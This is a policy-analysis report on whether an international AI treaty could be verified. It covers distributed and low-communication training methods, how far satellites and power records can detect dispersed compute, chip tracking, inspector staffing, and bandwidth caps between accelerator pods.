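| Method | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 198 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.84 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

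They also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work, that the bandwidth between regions was 2 to 5 Gbit/s and that training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. The comparison, which the researchers call "somewhat contrived," favors the new method because they did not reserve extra bandwidth for the conventional run, whereas a company normally would. Still, the distributed run was about as fast as a run using the same method inside one data center.

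The 12-billion-weight run tested speed. For quality, the researchers compared smaller models, using eight learners:

| Model | Text tests, conventional | Text tests, Decoupled DiLoCo | Image tests, conventional | Image tests, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion weights | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion weights | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

The text scores are practically equal, and the image scores are slightly lower. In a separate test with a 2-billion-weight model, Decoupled DiLoCo started slightly behind and moved ahead as the training data grew fiftyfold. This result is encouraging for larger runs, but the largest model in the quality comparison has about a fortieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

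If the method did work at that size, it would matter a great deal for a treaty, because the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B could be split among eight sites of 2,048 each, well below Koopmanschap and Barten's detection threshold of about 10,000. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, so scaling up the figure for 5-second steps and 4-bit updates gives about 11 Gbit/s per site at Meta's pace of 6.2 seconds per step. Ordinary data-parallel training would need about 1 Tbit/s per site.

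Google has reasons to develop such methods that are unrelated to hiding clusters, such as coping with chip failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, some chip failed about every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work only 27% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo. Google's announcement gives these two figures, but the paper also includes a stronger conventional system, which continues with the remaining chips after a failure and reached 58%.

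The method can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. In one experiment, a run with four permanent learners sometimes grew to as many as 16, to imitate spare capacity at night. It finished in 62% of the usual time with about the same test scores. A company could therefore serve users from a site during the day and add it to a training run at night, as long as the site's chips can hold and train a copy of the model.

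### Many small participants

Each of Google's learners is a group of chips joined by fast links, and Google controls them all. Training over the internet with volunteers or paid contributors is harder, because participants have slower connections, different hardware and no obligation to stay. Epoch AI takes 60 Mbit/s as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data-parallel methods would take about 5,000 years.

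The new methods have moved well beyond this. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 at a time and an average of 16.9. Each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, so the run was closer to twenty rented servers than to thousands of home computers.

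In each round, the participants trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 inner steps, and then exchanged updates. A program tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model, and chose which updates to include. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took an average of 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of the time training.

The connections may have been faster than the paper's stated download limit of 500 Mbit/s per node. After compression, each update is about 2 GB, and a participant has to download up to 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The reported 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each GPU, which would give an eight-GPU server 4 Gbit/s. Each participant's downloads also grow with the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, each would have to download about 2 TB per round unless someone combined the updates first.

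The finished model is comparable to older models trained on conventional clusters. It beat K2, an open model with 65 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on three of seven standard tests and lost on the other four. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.5% for K2 and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. After further training for conversation, it scored 63.9% on school-level math problems, well below K2's 79.0%. These results show that such a run can produce a usable model of this size, but not how much the slow links reduced quality, because the models were trained on different data.

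The company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B on much weaker hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train the model's 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The system used pipeline parallelism with seven stages, so no contributor held the whole model.

Uncompressed, the vectors for one 4,096-token sequence take up 671 megabits and would take over three seconds to send over a 200 Mbit/s line. The designers restricted the model so that each vector needed only about 1% as many numbers. This reduces the transfer time to a few hundredths of a second, compared with roughly 0.3 seconds of computation at a typical stage. Several GPUs held copies of the same stage, and every 20 steps they averaged a random 5% of their weights to keep the copies similar.

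The system coped with participants constantly joining and leaving, including 669 arrivals and 607 departures. It produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster. Its final loss was close to that of a conventional run, but that run used the same restricted model and partial averaging. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable participants but not any quality lost to compression.

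Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. The run admitted about 60 contributors at a time, alongside 44 nodes that the company ran itself. Only the company's nodes handled the first and last stages, which had 30% of the total computing capacity.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a newer project that aims for a larger model with the same basic approach. In an early run, the project split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages on single GPUs around the world, and reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. Because the run is early, it is better evidence of speed than of the quality of a finished model.

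One reason to expect this approach to suit large models is that they need less bandwidth per unit of computing power. Avraham and colleagues explain that doubling the length of the vectors doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage. However, if developers add more stages to fit the model onto small GPUs, each batch has to make more trips across the internet.

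### How far internet training is from the frontier

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth would probably not prevent much larger training runs over the internet. Internet runs were short of computing power, and the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier runs. Internet training had been growing about twentyfold a year and frontier training fivefold. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteer networks could gather enough chips to keep growing at that rate.

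The 2026 runs fit this assessment. Their compute follows from the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, except for Pluralis-8B, where the developers measured it:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each |
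| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors and 44 company nodes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one building | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 16,384 H100s |

A twentyfold increase in a year would have taken the largest training run over the internet to about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If frontier runs have kept growing, they now use more than 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

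But a treaty can set thresholds far below the compute used in frontier training runs. All three internet runs in the table used more than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, and Covenant-72B reached almost half of the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit. Its reported pace implies that training took about 80 days. At that pace, the same participants could have passed 10^24 FLOP in less than six months.

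Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Epoch AI also calculates that a network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is 20 times the draft's limit. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI's doubts about recruitment apply to open projects that depend on volunteers or small companies. A government that already owns 20,000 accelerators does not have to recruit anyone. It could spread them across many well-connected sites and use the same training methods. Its main obstacles would be engineering, secrecy and lost efficiency.

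### The cost of more participants

DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of copies rises. The copies' changes point in different directions, and much of the movement cancels out when they are averaged. Douillard and colleagues found the directions almost unrelated for most of the model. The average of M unrelated changes of equal length is shorter than each change by a factor of √M, so with 16 copies it is a quarter as long.

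To fix this, the researchers average the lengths and directions separately, so that the combined step keeps its normal length. For a 2-billion-weight model with 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the image score from 28.2% to 33.6%. Eight learners still did better on images, at 37.6%, and about the same on text. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce the remaining gap.

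Epoch AI expresses the loss as wasted computing power. Going from one copy to eight was equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with n participants needs

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much compute as a conventional run. This gives 1.8 for 20 participants, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The formula extrapolates a long way from small experiments, and better methods of combining updates could make it too pessimistic.

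This formula can be used to estimate how many H100s someone would need to repeat Meta's Llama run in the same time at smaller sites. Without any loss of efficiency, the 16,384 H100s would fill about 20 sites of 800 each. With the loss, the run would need about 43 such sites, or 34,000 H100s. Using twice as many chips would be very expensive for a company, but a government that wanted to avoid building a detectable cluster might accept the expense.

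The 2026 internet runs do little to test the formula for large numbers of participants, since Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 updates at a time. Pluralis chose not to add GPUs to its slowest stage because more copies would have increased the risk of the copies drifting apart. That run could have had more contributors, since 404 of the 612 computers or networks that asked to join never got in, mostly because the run was full.

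Training across a few well-connected sites is therefore much closer to practical use at the frontier than training across thousands of small ones. With eight sites, the estimated loss is a factor of 1.5 at most, and Google found little or no loss in its tests.

### Reinforcement learning and its rollouts

The methods described so far spread out the calculation of weight updates. In reinforcement learning, a developer can keep that calculation in one place and spread out the inference instead. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by the company Prime Intellect. The company started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, and trained it further on math and programming problems.

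Each step began with inference. Computers around the world ran the current model and produced 16 answers to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in total. Software checked the math answers and ran the programs against tests. A central group of GPUs then adjusted the weights to make the better answers to each problem more likely and the worse ones less likely, and sent the new weights back to the inference computers.

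Rollouts can be generated in parallel, like requests in ordinary serving, because no answer depends on another. They are also small. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens at about two bytes per token, all 4,096 come to about 80 MB of text. Sending the new weights back is harder, because they took up 62 GB and every site needs them.

Relay servers passed the weights on in pieces, so a site could start downloading before the relay had the whole file. Distribution took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. In one of the two main experiments, the central group had enough checked rollouts for the next batch 22 minutes after distribution ended, or 36 minutes after it began. Training on a batch took about 22 minutes.

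The central group kept training during this time on rollouts from slightly older weights. Answers from an earlier version of the model can still show which approaches work. In a preliminary test, a 1.5-billion-weight model improved as much with rollouts from weights up to four steps old as with fresh ones. The main run used weights about two steps old, which left about 44 minutes for a cycle that took 36.

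A larger model would be harder to train this way. At 590 Mbit/s, the 810 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take about three hours to arrive. With 22-minute steps, they would then be at least eight steps old, twice the longest delay in the test. The operator could use faster links, send the weights in fewer bits, or make each step longer, which longer rollouts would do.

Rollout sites also differ from ordinary serving sites in how often they need new weights. At one update every 22 minutes, a rollout site downloads new weights almost 2,000 times a month, compared with once for a service that changes models monthly. A limit on incoming data would therefore affect the rollout site far more.

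Since strangers ran many of the inference computers, Prime Intellect had to check their work. Each computer sent a short fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its answers. A trusted computer ran some of the finished answers through the model and compared the values it got with the fingerprints. It could process all the tokens of an answer at once, as in prefill, which made checking up to 100 times faster than generating.

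The trained model improved only modestly on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on a 2024 math competition and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming test, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The run is better evidence that scattered rollouts work in practice than that they can produce a much stronger model. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect used a centralized setup for INTELLECT-3, a larger model.

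### How much of training could be inference

In INTELLECT-2's main experiments, the inference computers used about 4.5 times as much computing power as the central group, or 82% of the total. Elsewhere in the report, Jaghouar and colleagues round the ratio to four to one.

A simple count of operations would suggest that training uses more compute than inference. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, because it needs no backward pass. If the central group trained on every token it received, inference would use only a quarter of the total operations. For a ratio of 4.5, the inference computers would have to generate about 13 tokens for every one used in training, unless the reported figure refers to the capacity of the chips instead of the operations they performed.

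Much of the extra inference comes from discarded answers. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model has nothing to learn from them. The system discards the set and generates more. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the share of inference to rise as developers move to harder problems, where useful answers are rarer. Epoch AI adds that generation makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units, so it takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations.

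The effect on a whole training run depends on how much of it is reinforcement learning. If INTELLECT-2's ratio applied, the shares would be:

| Reinforcement learning as a share of all training compute | Compute that scattered sites could do | Compute left for linked groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 92% |
| 50% | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | 74% | 26% |

When reinforcement learning is a small share of training compute, a developer still needs nearly the whole cluster for the first stage of training. If its share were 90%, a run with the same total compute and duration as Meta's would need only about 4,300 H100s in the linked group. The other 12,000 could generate rollouts at separate sites, each large enough to hold one serving instance. A treaty that counted only the linked group's operations would then miss about three quarters of the compute used to train the model.

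## What finding large clusters can and cannot show

Suppose inspectors search a country for large AI sites and find none that break a treaty. They can conclude that the country is complying only if three things are true:

1. The restricted activity needs a large cluster.
2. Inspectors can find every large cluster.
3. Inspectors can work out what each cluster is doing.

Whether these premises hold depends on what the treaty restricts. A limit on training runs applies to single large computations. A limit on total inference would cap the work that a country's AI systems do for their users across all sites. A ban on a particular model, perhaps one that can help people build weapons, would forbid anyone to run even one copy.

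### Which activities need a large cluster

The number of accelerators that a forbidden training run needs depends on the treaty's threshold. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a violator who wants to finish in 100 days would need:

| Size of the run | H100s needed | Proposals that ban training above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 117 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,170 | 1 |
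| 10^26 FLOP | 11,700 | 0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 117,000 | 2 |

The last column comes from the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect a site to be detectable at 10,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs more than ten times that many chips, while a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 15 eight-GPU servers. Finding no large sites is therefore good evidence of compliance with the loosest of these limits, but almost no evidence of compliance with the strictest.

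Even the largest training run can be split across sites. With low-communication training, about 22 sites of just under 10,000 H100s each could complete 10^27 FLOP in the same time, if efficiency losses at that scale match those measured in small experiments. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralized, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile."

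*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a training threshold works only if models below it remain harmless. That gets harder to guarantee as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a treaty with an initial limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to lower it to 10^24 after a little over six years to prevent the same capabilities. A violator would then need 117 H100s instead of 117,000. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms partly to slow this decline in the computing power needed.

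Inference has no comparable minimum. A limit on total inference covers the sum across many instances, each of which can run at a different site. Running even one instance of a particular model violates a ban on that model. Large open models run on a server with eight accelerators that draws about 10 kilowatts, and some small models run on a laptop.

### How small a site searchers can find

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish AI data centers in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten focus on cooling, and compare what sites of different sizes need with what ordinary buildings have:

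| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air-conditioning.

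Electricity records are also less useful for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Inspectors could check that many, although they would have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines with similar loads. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load of that size would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

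Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Part of Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four cases are too few to rule out that the program can recognize some small sites. If it could recognize half of them, it would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on a single analysis of public data. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

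Sites of every size are harder to find when a government deliberately hides them. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also stress that the effects of concealment are very uncertain.

Scher and colleagues expect to find much smaller sites because their plan relies on governments searching their own territory. A government can require owners to report their chips, demand sales records and interview the technicians who build data centers. Under the plan, authorities would register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding everything above 16 would take about two years. This could work against private owners who ignore the rules, but foreign inspectors can't count on a government that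 is hiding chips to hand over complete records.

The 10,000 figure will also change as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect cooling equipment, and the amount of cooling a site needs depends on its power use, not its computing speed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. Epoch AI expects it to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and would support about 22,900 at the projected one, so a site too small for satellites to recognize could have more than twice as much computing power as it could today.

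### What a known site is doing

Epoch AI can estimate the Omaha site's computing power from satellite images and public documents, but it can't tell what the chips are doing. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use.

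Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, such sites may be used for experiments, training or serving users, and a network may or may not connect the buildings at a site. Training depends most on that network. A site with 100,000 accelerators could be one training cluster or several thousand separate serving instances.

Training leaves traces, such as sudden jumps in power draw, but the heavy traffic between copies of a model stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders cannot observe it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that many methods based on power or traffic are easy to fool. These methods would work better if inspectors could first read the operator's code and measure the chips during an approved task, then check later that the measurements still match, but the operator would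 have to give them access.

To enforce a limit on total inference, inspectors would also need to know which model a site runs and how fast it runs. If 100,000 H100s ran Llama 3.1 405B at the speed Meta reported for 16 GPUs, they could produce about 6 million output tokens per second. If they ran DeepSeek-V3 at the speed LMSYS measured, they could produce about 280 million. Inspectors can therefore infer little from a site's size about how much text it produces, even if they know that it only serves users. A treaty could limit chip-hours instead of tokens, but operators could then produce more with the same allowance by switching to a more efficient model.

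To enforce a ban on a particular model, inspectors must identify the weights, since the same servers can run a permitted model or a forbidden one. They could compute a hash of the weights, which is a short fingerprint, and compare it with the forbidden model's hash. But even a small change to the weights changes the hash, so inspectors would need other ways to detect modified versions. This method also works only on servers that inspectors know about.

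### 100,000 accelerators at one site or at 1,000

Suppose one country puts 100,000 H100s at a single 100 MW site, and another spreads the same number over 1,000 sites of 0.1 MW each. Both use them to summarize 20,000-token contracts with Llama 3.1 405B, running each instance of the model on 16 GPUs.

| | One site | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s per site | 100,000 | 100 |
| Instances in total | 6,250 | 6,000 |
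| Summaries per hour | 4.8 million | 4.6 million |
| Distinctive in satellite images | Yes | No |
| Time for one site to reach 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| Time for one site to reach 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 32 years |

The second country loses 4% of its output because each site has four GPUs left over after filling six instances. The two countries do almost the same amount of inference, but satellite images would show a huge AI facility in the first and no visible one in the second. The capacity found in a search for large sites is only a minimum for a country's total. If the search finds nothing, that minimum is zero, which is no evidence that the country does little inference.

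Dispersal affects training much more than inference. A single small site would need 32 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If all 1,000 sites trained together with low-communication methods, they might finish in about 45 days, but this assumes that the efficiency losses measured in experiments with a few copies of the model can be extrapolated to 1,000. The absence of large sites is therefore weak evidence that no large training runs are under way, and even weaker evidence that there is no large-scale inference.

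Keeping two people on duty at all times at each of 1,000 sites would also cost $840 million a year under the earlier assumptions, about a fifth of the price of renting the servers. A company would rarely accept this cost, but a government might if it valued secrecy enough.

Other evidence can reveal large-scale inference. A chatbot with millions of users is public, so foreign governments can open accounts and test it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests looking at a country's economic output, which should show the effects of widespread use of powerful AI. But it warns that a government could use AI for cyber operations, or to develop better AI, without outsiders noticing.

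### Tracking chips instead of buildings

The main alternative is to track AI chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this approach, with searches for secret data centers only as a supplement. Tracking chips avoids inspecting the many data centers that contain no AI chips, some of which handle government secrets. It is also practical, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced processors.

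In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor each new chip from fabrication to installation at a declared site. Countries would register the location, type and serial number of their chips, update the register every 90 days, and announce transfers at least 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction. If 100,000 chips left the factory and never reached a declared site, inspectors would notice that they were missing, whether they had gone to one building or a thousand.

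Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the sites of only 15%. Further work could trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. A million missing chips would fill the 1,000 sites in the example ten times over. The problem should shrink with time, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years and inspectors would track their replacements.

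Inspectors also have to check what the tracked chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task in two. Inspectors check that operators describe their declared work truthfully, and they make sure that no undeclared work takes place. For both, the researchers propose six largely independent kinds of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
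- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

Inspectors can check declared work by repeating part of it in a data center that both sides trust. Inference suits this method because an inspector can repeat one answer without reproducing what happened on other instances, although an exact match requires software that produces repeatable answers. The data center must also keep the weights and code secret, since they may be among a country's most sensitive information. No such center exists yet, and building one could take years of joint work.

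To rule out undeclared work, inspectors can compare the hours that the chips were available with the hours that they have verified:

unverified chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

A site with 10,000 H100s provides 24 million chip-hours over 100 days. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 of them, or 1.2%. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the site's chip-hours. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 88% would be enough. A stricter training limit therefore requires inspectors to account for chip-hours more precisely, as well as search for smaller sites.

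Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress, while whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. Their proposals apply only to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not catch someone running a forbidden model on one server. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also combines chip tracking and a register of locations with on-site inspections.

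Tracking chips is a better way to enforce a limit on total inference than searching for buildings. The number of chips sets a maximum for a country's inference capacity, provided few chips are missing. Even a small gap is a problem for a ban on a particular model, because one missing server could run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends also protecting the weights, by keeping them at a few closely monitored sites from which nobody can copy them. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop, and it would come too late for models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models, so their draft restricts only large-scale further training of them.

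### What dispersal costs the inspectors

A register can cover any number of sites, but each site adds to the inspectors' work. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires continuous monitoring, initially by inspectors with ongoing physical access. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 4.2 full-time staff. Doing so at each of 1,000 sites would take 4,200 people, 15 times the number of inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. A single large site could have ten inspectors on duty at all times with a staff of 42.

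Occasional visits would need far fewer people. Sending two inspectors to each of the 1,000 sites for two days, four times a year, would take 16,000 working days, or about 80 inspectors working 200 days a year each. Cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities in a similar way, using over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors.

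Repeating declared work need not become more expensive. Suppose 1% of an operator's declared answers are false. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result is the same whether the answers come from one site or a thousand, as long as the inspectors can sample from the complete records. To get the same assurance about each of a thousand sites separately, they would need 300 answers from every site, or 300,000 in total.

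The draft also bars countries from putting their chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets inspectors require them to merge sites. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to larger monitored facilities, but could keep using them remotely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one includes such consolidation.

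Concentrating AI services in monitored facilities would be a modest sacrifice, since instances of a model work just as well side by side as they do far apart. Countries that require data to stay within their borders would each need a monitored site. Inspectors would have far fewer places to visit, and any AI site outside the monitored facilities would be suspicious.

### How the draft treaty defines a cluster

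A treaty that covers clusters needs a rule for which chips count as one cluster. The draft by Scher and colleagues originally covered any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It treats chips as one set if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Two 16-GPU instances of Llama 3.1 405B in the same building therefore count as one covered cluster of 32 H100s, although they exchange no data. If the operator moves one to another city, each has exactly 16 H100s and is not covered by itself. The draft does not settle whether the two instances are working together if a load balancer divides one chatbot's requests between them. Each request runs on a single instance, which suggests that the workloads are separate, but one could also argue that the instances are working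 together because they belong to the same service.

The answer could determine whether the definition covers a dispersed service. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 sites has 100 H100s and is clearly covered. With 16 H100s per site, the same chips would fill 6,250 sites, and the definition would cover none of them if separate instances do not count as working together. The draft would still forbid countries from breaking up clusters to escape coverage, and inspectors would notice from sales and production records that 100,000 chips were missing from the register.

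The definition is clearer for training, because copies of a model that combine their updates are working together, even over a slow connection. Enforcing the rule is harder, because inspectors who find one small group of chips may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains how this concern led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to change the draft.

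Since April 2026, the definition has also covered any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, so the new limit allows only nine H200s, where the old one allowed 16. MIRI calculates that someone secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips would now need five times as many sites, or tens of thousands in total. Technicians who might report what they saw would have to visit all of them. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

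The memory limit also affects inference. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 GB, so any instance that keeps them all in accelerator memory is now a covered cluster, however slow its chips are. A server with eight H200s can run DeepSeek-V3 and is still below the limit.

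## Restricting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors who visit a registered site with 100,000 accelerators still have to find out whether it trains models or serves them. They could ask to see the operator's code, or they could change the wiring so that the site can serve users but can hardly train. The new wiring would divide the accelerators into groups called pods, each large enough to hold a working copy of a model. Links inside a pod would be fast, but an interconnect limit would cap the speed of its slow link to everything outside.

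Such a limit would barely affect a text service, because its instances exchange no data with each other. Copies of a model in training, however, would have to send their updates over the slow link. When accounting for chip-hours, inspectors could count time behind a working limit as time not spent on a large training run, without learning what the chips computed.

### Limits in the chips and limits in the cables

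An early version of the idea comes from US export policy. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security led to a proposal to limit chips' communication with anything outside an approved pod to less than 1 GB/s. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND developed a related idea, the "fixed set".

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Each chip would accept fast connections only from the other chips in its pod, and would stop working if it detected altered firmware or additional chips. In a more flexible design, the "adjustable cap", each chip would check the cryptographic identities of the chips it connects to and refuse connections beyond a permitted number, which a regulator could raise or lower.

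Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a fixed set of chips needs a secure way to accept replacements but no other new chips. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this as an open question, along with the right pod size and bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits built into the chips as "speculative", the lowest of its four grades, and limits imposed from outside as "near-term".

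*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes putting the limit in the network equipment, so it also works for chips already in use. Every pod would have a physical switch with two settings, for example 1 Mbit/s and 400 Gbit/s. Inspectors could confirm the setting with cameras and occasional visits, without access to the weights, code or data. The paper estimates that this would take less than two years to develop.

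### Where the figure of 1 Mbit/s comes from

The report's example uses pods of 128 H100s, the size of the groups in which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Such a pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction for ordinary training and 85 KB/s to receive text for inference. A cap just below 131 GB/s would not be enough, because low-communication training needs far less. The report therefore assumes that a violator could send 100 times less data per exchange and exchange it 100 times less often:

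131 GB/s / (100 × 100) = 13.1 MB/s

The report divides the bandwidth limit by roughly 100 again, to 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s), to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold. That still leaves room for the 85 KB/s of text.

Both factors of 100 come from experiments on much smaller models. DiLoCo worked well with 500 inner steps on a model with 150 million weights. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, it did slightly worse than ordinary training when it used 125 inner steps, and worse still when it used 500. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The report calls its allowance for low-communication training rough and "a large source of error", and presents the cap as an illustration.

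Under this cap, a single exchange of full gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. With the assumed low-communication methods, Meta's 64-day training run would take about 18 years. One pod training alone would take about 22 years, so linking 128 pods would bring almost no benefit.

The report also checks pipeline parallelism. It imagines a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with unusually short vectors of 5,000 values. At 16 bits per value, the cap lets through

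125 KB/s / (5,000 values × 2 bytes) = 12.5 tokens per second

Even with vectors compressed a hundredfold, the model would process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Llama did in training.

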